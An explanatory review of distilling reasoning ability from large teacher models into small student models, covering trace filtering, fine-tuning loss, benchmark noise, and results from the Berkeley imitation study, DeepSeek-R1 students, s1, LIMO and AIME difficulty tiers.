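# Training small language models on a larger model's output: when it carries over to harder reasoning tests

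## How teacher-generated training works and how transfer is measured

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, which is usually larger. For reasoning tasks, the text consists of problems in mathematics, science or programming with worked solutions. Small models often solve such problems much better after this training, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends, because a student may improve only on problems like those it trained on. If it also improves on test problems that are harder than the training problems, or of a different kind, the improvement has transferred.

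The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cost-effective way to move skills from large, expensive models into small ones, so a small model's value depends largely on how well those skills transfer. Transfer also affects how far abilities that laboratories want to restrict can spread. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that developers can copy abilities without building equally strong safeguards, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats the practice as a safety issue. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, student models trained on exact reasoning beat those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

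### From one problem to a trained student

A distillation project starts with a collection of problems with known answers, taken from competition archives, textbooks or websites. An example is counting the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 5, where the answer is 114.

The teacher receives the problem and writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so repeated attempts differ. If it makes four attempts, two might count the 142 multiples of 7, subtract the 28 that are also multiples of 5, and arrive at 114. Another might start by subtracting all 199 multiples of 5, get a negative number, backtrack, and also end at 114. The last might subtract nothing and give 142. The written reasoning that leads to an answer is called a trace, and a long trace includes detours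 and checks like the one with the negative number.

A program then compares each final answer with the known answer, 114, and discards the attempt that ended in 142. The remaining attempts are called verified traces. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the same standard filter, which keeps an example only if the teacher's answer matches the known one.

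Filtering traces by their final answer lets through a trace with two errors that cancel out. It also removes every problem the teacher never solves, so the training set leans towards what the teacher finds manageable. Showing the teacher the answer and asking it to write the reasoning can keep those problems in the data, but the resulting traces train worse students. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on traces written with and without sight of the answer. In one experiment, the student trained on traces written without the answer solved 86 test items that the other student missed, and the other student solved 8 that the first missed.

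Some projects have a model write the problems too. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 list topics within eight subjects and write a problem and answer for each topic. GPT-5 and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, then independently checked each problem, which was kept only if both judged it well posed and its answer correct. Zhu and colleagues used a different teacher, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, to generate the traces because GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning. The final dataset has 9,225 problems, with solutions averaging over 11,000 words.

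The last step before testing is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the student so that it gives higher probability to the text of the traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,r,\,y)\,\in\, D} \log P_S(r, y \mid x)$$

Here *D* is the set of verified examples, *x* is a problem, *r* the teacher's trace and *y* its final answer. *P<sub>S</sub>*(*r*, *y* | *x*) is the probability that the student *S*, given the problem, would write exactly that trace and that answer. The student writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

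$$\log P_S(r, y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_S(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

where *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>T</sub>* are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer. Each token adds its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, to the loss. A token to which the student already gives 90% adds about 0.1. A token at 1% adds 4.6. Most of the pressure to change therefore falls where the teacher writes something the student would not have written. The loss takes no account of whether a step is correct or important, and the "114" at the end is a few tokens among what may be thousands.

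The student in this setup trains only on text the teacher generated. It doesn't use the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens, because commercial providers often withhold them and different model families split text into different tokens. During training the student continues from the teacher's text, but at test time it must continue from its own, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation tries to reduce this mismatch by having the student generate text during training and the teacher score each token.

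### Where the student starts

A base model has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from the web, books and code. An instruct model is a base model further trained to follow instructions. A reasoning model has already learned, often from a teacher, to write long traces before it answers.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found large differences when they tested all three kinds of model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, solved 3% of the problems as a base model and 12% in its instruct version. A closely related 7-billion-parameter model solved 52% after the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its large reasoning model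 R1 into it. A student that scores 19% after training has therefore gained 16 points if it started as the base model, gained 7 if it started as the instruct version, or lost 33 if it started as the distilled model. Many comparisons leave out the student's score before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues reexamined experiments that had compared students only with each other, added the scores from before training, and found that distillation had made many of the students worse.

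### What "harder" can mean

A test can be harder than the training data, as when a student model trains on school-level algebra and then takes an olympiad exam. It can cover another domain, as when a student trained only on mathematics takes a test in chemistry or programming. Or it can contain unseen problems from the same benchmark, as when a student trained on past AIME papers takes next year's.

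Scores on different tests can move in different directions within a single training run. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics traces alone. Its score rose from 15% to 55% on AIME 2024, from 38% to 48% on programming, and from 42% to 52% on graduate-level science, but fell from 64% to 62% on instruction following. The programming score had dropped to 16% early in the run, so measured transfer also depends on when the model is tested.

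Unseen items give the weakest evidence of the three, because a new item may closely resemble one in the student's training data. Filters that look for matching text miss semantic duplicates, which are training items that require the same solution as a test item but are worded differently. Test items can also leak through pretraining. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

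### The tests

Nine tests recur in the experiments. The table's last column gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for a model that is right 60% of the time and has one attempt per question.

| Test | What it contains | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 1.3 |
| MATH500 | High-school competition problems, a sample of the larger MATH set | 500 | 2.2 |
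| AIME | One year's two competition papers; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 | 8.9 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems; most studies use the English text-only mathematics part | about 675 | 1.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice in physics, chemistry and biology | 198 | 3.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice across 14 subjects, up to ten options each | about 12,000 | 0.4 |
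| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, dated so that testers can pick recent ones | 400 to 1,055, by release | 2.4 to 1.5 |
| OJBench | Harder programming problems from national and university contests | 232 | 3.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions from many disciplines | 2,500 | 1.0 |

By late 2026, GSM8K, MATH500, AIME and GPQA-Diamond are saturated for the strongest models, which all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. MMLU-Pro and the older LiveCodeBench releases have little room left, and Humanity's Last Exam has more, though much less than in 2025. AIME is still informative for small student models because many of them fail most of its problems. MATH500 is often uninformative even for small students. For example, *STEPS* (2026) measured 97% on it for Qwen3-8B before any further training.

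### Two ways of counting

Suppose a student tries one AIME problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. The problem adds 0.25 to the student's avg@16, which is the share of correct answers averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. It adds a full 1 to coverage@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Many papers write pass@1 for the average and pass@*k* for coverage. With *n* attempts of which *c* are correct, the usual estimate of pass@*k* for a problem is

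$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* include a correct one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) points out that when *k* equals *n*, it is 1 if any of the student's attempts was correct and 0 otherwise.

A model's average score and its coverage can rise by very different amounts. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared s1.1-7B, a student trained on a larger model's traces, with the instruct model it started from. On AIME 2024, its average score rose by 6 points and its coverage in ten attempts by 13.5, so it was solving problems that the instruct model had missed in all ten tries. DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning (practice on its own attempts, with a reward for correct ones), gained 9 points on average but only 0.2 in coverage, so it had mostly become more reliable on problems it could already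 solve in some attempts.

Coverage varies more between runs than the average does, because a single lucky answer is enough to count a problem as solved. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated an eight-attempt evaluation of one model on AIME 2024 sixteen times. The average was 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and coverage was 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

### How much of a gain is noise

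AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model with 60% accuracy and one attempt per question, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, it would be about 3.5 points at the same accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a score of 60% on AIME, the interval is about 42% to 78%.

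Two sources of chance affect this figure. A model may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next, which is answer noise. The 30 questions are also only a sample of those the examiners could have set, and a different set might have suited the model better, which is question noise. More attempts reduce answer noise but not question noise. Miller works through a case in which the model's chances of solving the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On a 30-question test, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one attempt per question, 5.4 with 32, and 5.3 with infinitely many.

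Treating 32 attempts at 30 questions as 960 separate results would reduce the error to 1.6 points, but that is roughly how much the score would vary if the model repeated the same questions, not how much it would vary on different ones. Even for measuring variation on the same questions, *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found 16 attempts per AIME problem too few and recommends at least 64. *STEPS* calculates its intervals by resampling the questions. Qwen3-8B scores 76% on AIME 2024, with a 95% interval from 63% to 88%, and 58% on GPQA-Diamond, with an interval from 52% to 64%.

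Distillation experiments, fortunately, need the difference between two models more than either score. If a student sat one AIME paper before training and another after it, with one attempt per question, the two scores would have to differ by about 25 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. On the same paper the requirement falls. A question that defeats both versions contributes a difference of zero however hard it is, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. In symbols, with *A* and *B* for the two models' results on a question,

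$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the covariance is large when both find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two models there must differ by 11 points without pairing and by 8 with it. Pairing together with many attempts per question brings the threshold down to between 2 and 4.

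Running more attempts at the same questions does not eliminate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A student may have gained on geometry and lost on combinatorics, in which case a test with a different mix would show a different change. Training also adds random variation, since a second run with another random seed yields a slightly different student.

A gain is marginal if it is no larger than the spread expected from random seeds, sampled answers and the small number of test questions. After SFT and some reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues' student model went from 80.8% to 82.7% on AIME 2026 and from 7.3% to 9.0% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. The AIME gain is marginal, but the slightly smaller gain on Humanity's Last Exam is statistically significant because it was measured on about two thousand questions.

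### Gains that shrink on a second look

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models twenty times each and found that scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster shifted its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They then retested a range of published models under one protocol, with ten runs each on AIME. The table gives mean scores in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

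| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 (reinforcement learning) | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 (reinforcement learning) | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| **Start: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| s1.1 (SFT on traces) | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 |
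| OpenThinker (SFT on traces) | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |
| OpenThinker2 (SFT on traces) | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain when they retested the models. Among the models that started from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. Gains from SFT on a larger model's traces held up much better, on both the older and newer AIME exams.

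The ± figures in the table describe single runs. A mean of ten runs varies about a third as much, so STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is probably more than answer noise, though a gain of under 2 points on AIME 2025 weakens that evidence. The table also doesn't compare the training methods fairly, because the reinforcement-learning models started from a student that DeepSeek had already distilled, while the SFT models started from an instruct model with far more left to gain. One SFT model, OpenThinker2, easily beat the first OpenThinker on AIME but scored lower on MATH500 (82% against 88%) and OlympiadBench (47% against 56%). Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign that its developers had fitted the training data to particular tests.

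A follow-up, *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026), measured the noise by testing Qwen3-8B twice with no training in between. Each test gave the model 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. In the first test, the model failed every attempt at 25 problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, each with one correct answer in 128. A study that counted newly solved problems after training would have reported these 7 as new abilities.

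Xu and colleagues pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, 1,408 attempts per problem, as a baseline. They then trained some copies of the model on traces from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI (distillation), and others on the model's own solutions (self-training), and tested each problem separately against the baseline. Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, while three forms of self-training improved between none and 2. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between the methods was not significant.

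## From imitating ChatGPT to distilling DeepSeek-R1

Two early distillation experiments had opposite results. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and found almost no improvement in what the models knew or could solve. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained small open models on traces from its reasoning model R1, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, on competition mathematics. The models are now several generations old, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why only the second worked. Later controlled studies vary one factor at a time.

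### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on outputs from OpenAI's models and reported that they performed nearly as well as the originals. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA. The training data was mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, about 50,000 of them. It also included some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

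About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues tested the students on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics on Wikipedia) and HumanEval (programming). On all three benchmarks, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more dialogues didn't improve the scores, but starting from a larger model did.

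The raters had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the untrained model's answers and 98% of that student's. In one example, the student was asked how one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms improves on an older one. Its answer had an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, much like ChatGPT's, but the content was completely wrong, which a rater without the relevant expertise could easily miss.

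This outcome is unsurprising given how SFT works. Confident openings and bulleted lists recur in thousands of dialogues, but a particular fact may appear only once, so the student gets far more practice at the style. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set. They also warn that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess.

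Imitation worked much better when the researchers targeted a single task. They started with ten examples from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT dialogues | 10 | 15 |
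| 6,000 questions resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

The larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Six thousand questions can contain only a small share of the facts the test covers, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer briefly and to draw on knowledge the model already had. Format may also explain part of the loss after training on dialogues, because the test requires an exact match and a chatty answer can fail it. Gudibande and colleagues likewise suspect a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Either way, the students improved only where the training data closely resembled the test.

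Microsoft researchers soon replied that the earlier students had too little to learn from. In *Orca*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) added instructions to their prompts that asked the teacher to explain its reasoning, and collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. Their 13-billion-parameter student scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and roughly matched ChatGPT. Orca started from the same generation of LLaMA models as Vicuna, so a better base model can't account for its lead. But it had more than 80 times as many training examples, and its prompts came from a collection of academic tasks rather than from everyday chat, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the explanations.

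### How DeepSeek made its training data

DeepSeek trained R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, mainly with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes both R1 and its students. The students' training set had 804,745 examples. About 627,000 were reasoning problems with traces, and the other 178,000 covered general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

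For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek kept only verified traces. It checked most of the answers with rules and, where rules weren't enough, used its earlier model V3 to compare the answer with a reference. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Much of the general data came from the set it had used to fine-tune V3.

In its data section, *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the reasoning traces to an intermediate version of the model, saved after a first round of reinforcement learning, though elsewhere it describes the examples as R1's output. DeepSeek then used the same data to train R1 further.

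| Subject | Examples | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. The mathematics and programming traces make up about 92% of the text because they are so long.

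### What the students scored

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on this data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives each student's average accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o and R1 for comparison. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, 16 on MATH500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
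|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| *GPT-4o, for comparison* | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| *R1, for comparison* | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

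The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but only about half as high on LiveCodeBench and 16 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. The 7-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o by 46 points on AIME but just matched it on GPQA-Diamond. Only the three students with 14 billion parameters or more clearly beat GPT-4o on all four tests. Their AIME scores are too close to rank them, because the test has only 30 questions.

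DeepSeek didn't publish the students' scores from before distillation, so the table doesn't show how much each one gained. The gains on AIME were certainly large, since the base version of a closely related 7-billion-parameter model solved only 3% of the problems when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it. GPQA-Diamond would be the most interesting case for transfer, because science made up just over 1% of the training examples, but without the earlier scores it isn't clear how much of their scientific ability the students had before distillation.

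The AIME scores are also weak evidence of transfer to harder problems. The mathematics problems in the training data came from competitions held before 2023, so the 2024 exam was new, but they varied widely in difficulty and may well have included some as hard as the exam's. DeepSeek removed training text that shared any run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases.

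Others have reproduced DeepSeek's reported scores fairly closely. In Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to rebuild R1's training openly, five of the six students scored 3 to 7 points lower on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek reported, and the smallest scored 2 points higher. On the other three tests, every result was within 2.5 points of DeepSeek's. The project also trained its own student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, programming and science. It scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's student in the same comparison. It was also slightly ahead on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but 4.5 points behind on MATH500. DeepSeek's general examples, and more than half of its data overall, were evidently not essential.

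### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 attempts per step, that came to over 5 million attempts. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 91.6% on MATH500, 55.0% on GPQA-Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled student, which started from the same base model, scored 25.6, 2.7, 7.1 and 17.0 points higher.

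Both models started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the base model can't explain the gap. A longer run or a better reinforcement-learning method might have narrowed it, however, and *DeepSeek-R1* limits its conclusion to the kind of training it used. Distillation is also cheap only once a teacher exists. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000, including its predecessor R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data but not the base model's pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

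### Why the results differ

The most visible difference is the length of the training text. Gudibande and colleagues trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens, and the average mathematics example in DeepSeek's data is three times that long. Long traces could still require changes to the student in 2025. According to the model card for Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, the developers changed how Qwen2.5-Math-7B encodes each token's position so that it could train on 32,000 tokens at a time.

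Experiments in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) also suggest that written reasoning helps. The paper trained students to carry out tasks on websites from a teacher's recorded actions. A student trained with the teacher's reasoning included completed 41.5% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 33.6% without it. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters was worse than removing it, at 31.0%. The complete passages averaged only about 1,000 characters, so these results support including reasoning but don't show that it should be as long as R1's.

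Training on long traces can also fail. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's full traces for about 1,000 difficult problems. Its average on four mathematics tests fell from 24.6% to 16.6%, and training on R1's short final solutions gave almost the same result, 16.3%. Some caution is needed because Deng and colleagues also measured 2.2% on AIME 2024 for a published student model trained on this dataset, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 19.0% for what appears to be the same model. Test settings, such as the maximum answer length, can make a large difference for models that write long traces.

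Checking the answers may also explain the difference. DeepSeek kept only solutions with correct answers, while the ShareGPT dialogues contained whatever ChatGPT had written, including its mistakes. But Deng and colleagues cite research in which student models learned from traces containing factual errors, which suggests that the structure of the reasoning may matter more than the correctness of every step. Neither DeepSeek nor the Berkeley group trained the same student on checked and unchecked versions of the same data. Such a comparison would be impossible for much of the chat data, because a request for a poem or a business plan has no correct answer.

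The choice of subject probably explains a good deal of the difference. DeepSeek trained its students mostly on mathematics and programming, and reported their scores on mathematics, programming and science. This resembles the Berkeley group's successful experiment with Natural Questions more than its attempt to imitate ChatGPT broadly. DeepSeek tested R1 itself on factual recall but reported no such scores for the students, so its results don't contradict the finding that imitation adds little knowledge. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, though. Gudibande and colleagues found that 16% of the 50 ShareGPT prompts they inspected were about coding, yet their students didn't improve on HumanEval.

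Finally, DeepSeek's students started from much stronger models. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47% on AIME through reinforcement learning, without a teacher's traces, and a 2023 LLaMA model may not have had comparable ability to draw on. Some of that ability could have come from other models' outputs in the pretraining data. To test for this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruct version. So a base model could learn to reason better without having seen traces from a reasoning model, although 22.3% is far below the 55.5% scored by the distilled student that started from Qwen2-Math-7B's successor.

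Between 2023 and 2025, the teacher, the amount of data, the length of the traces, the checking of answers, the subjects and the base models all changed, so the two studies cannot separate the effects of these factors. Separating them would take experiments such as training Qwen2.5 on ChatGPT dialogues, or on R1's traces without removing the wrong answers. Later studies come much closer to such experiments. The s1 and LIMO projects cut the data to about a thousand examples, and *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026) trained the same five base models on traces from a range of teachers.

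## One thousand examples and the difficulty ladder of AIME 2024

DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 examples. Within weeks of R1's release, two academic groups reported that a 32-billion-parameter student trained on about a thousand examples could outperform OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on competition mathematics. In April 2025, a third group trained the same student on sets of different sizes and checked which AIME problems each version could solve. A thousand examples were almost enough for the exam's medium problems. The hard problems required many more, and none of the training sets helped with the hardest four.

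### Two very small training sets

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generate a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted items, then every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve, which left 24,496. They filled most of the final set by picking one of 50 subject areas at random, drawing a question from it with a preference for long traces, and repeating this until they had 1,000. They didn't require the traces to be correct. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the final traces reach the right answer, yet a student model can evidently learn a lot from them.

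Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Budget forcing, a technique used at test time, raised the AIME score further to 56.7%. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

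Muennighoff and colleagues credit much of the result to how they selected the 1,000 examples. A student trained on those examples scored 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 random traces from the same pool and 53.3% for one trained on all 59,000. However, each student answered each of the 30 problems only once. The 95% interval for the full set's score relative to that of the selected examples runs from 13 points lower to 20 points higher, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit from more data.

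Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected even more strictly in *LIMO*, narrowing tens of millions of problems to 817. They discarded problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that R1 and other strong reasoning models often failed. The solutions came from human experts and several models, including R1. They kept only correct solutions and chose among them for clear structure, full explanation and frequent checking. After training, the same student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

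Both groups think the student already had the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student was pretrained on large amounts of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result. Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model but was pretrained on less and poorer mathematical text. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. The 817 examples therefore can't have supplied most of the mathematics the newer model used.

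The student's size seems to matter too. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a 7-billion-parameter student trained on s1's questions and found that it had gained only 7 points on AIME 2024. *LIMR* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can suit small models better than SFT when there is so little data.

### Sorting the exam by difficulty

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested which problems the thousand examples had made solvable. They gave six models eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. One was the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and two were students trained on about a thousand examples: LIMO and s1.1, which uses s1's questions with R1's traces in place of Gemini's. The other three had far more training: R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and STILL-3-32B, which can run Python code as it reasons. Models that reliably solved the harder problems generally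 solved the easier ones too, so the researchers sorted the 30 problems into four tiers. The last three columns give average accuracy in percent.

| Tier | Problems | Rule | Starting model | s1.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Starting model scores above 50% | 71.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 10 | Students with about 1,000 examples score above 50% | 13.8 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| Hard | 12 | All remaining problems | 1.0 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
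| Extremely hard | 4 | Under 10% across all models | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The last rule presumably refers to an average over the models, since STILL-3 was right in 25% of its attempts at these four problems.

Part of the pattern is true by construction because the tiers are defined by model scores. The medium tier consists of problems that student models usually solve after training on about 1,000 examples, so the finding that 1,000 examples are enough for it is partly circular. The near-zero scores on the hardest tier are partly circular for the same reason. Sorting the problems by how many human contestants solved them would have avoided this.

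The circularity matters less for the student models that Sun and colleagues later trained, because those models weren't used to set the tiers. The tier definitions also don't determine how quickly scores rise with more data, or whether the subject of the training problems matters. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on AIME 2025 with newly defined tiers.

### What more data adds

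Sun and colleagues trained their own student models on verified R1 traces from OpenR1-Math-220k, the mathematics collection from Hugging Face's Open R1 project. All scores in the table are percentages, and the last two columns cover the whole exam.

| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | avg@8 | coverage@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 33.3 |
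| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 53.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 63.3 |
| 1,000 (mean of four runs) | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 | 86.7 (32 attempts) |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 77.0 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 83.0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 80.0 |

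With 100 traces, the student got worse, even on the easy problems. Each student trained on its data five times in batches of 32, so 100 traces meant only about 16 updates, compared with 156 for 1,000 traces and over 3,000 for 20,000. Sixteen updates may have disturbed the student's old way of solving problems without establishing a new one. The design can't separate the effect of more data from that of more training.

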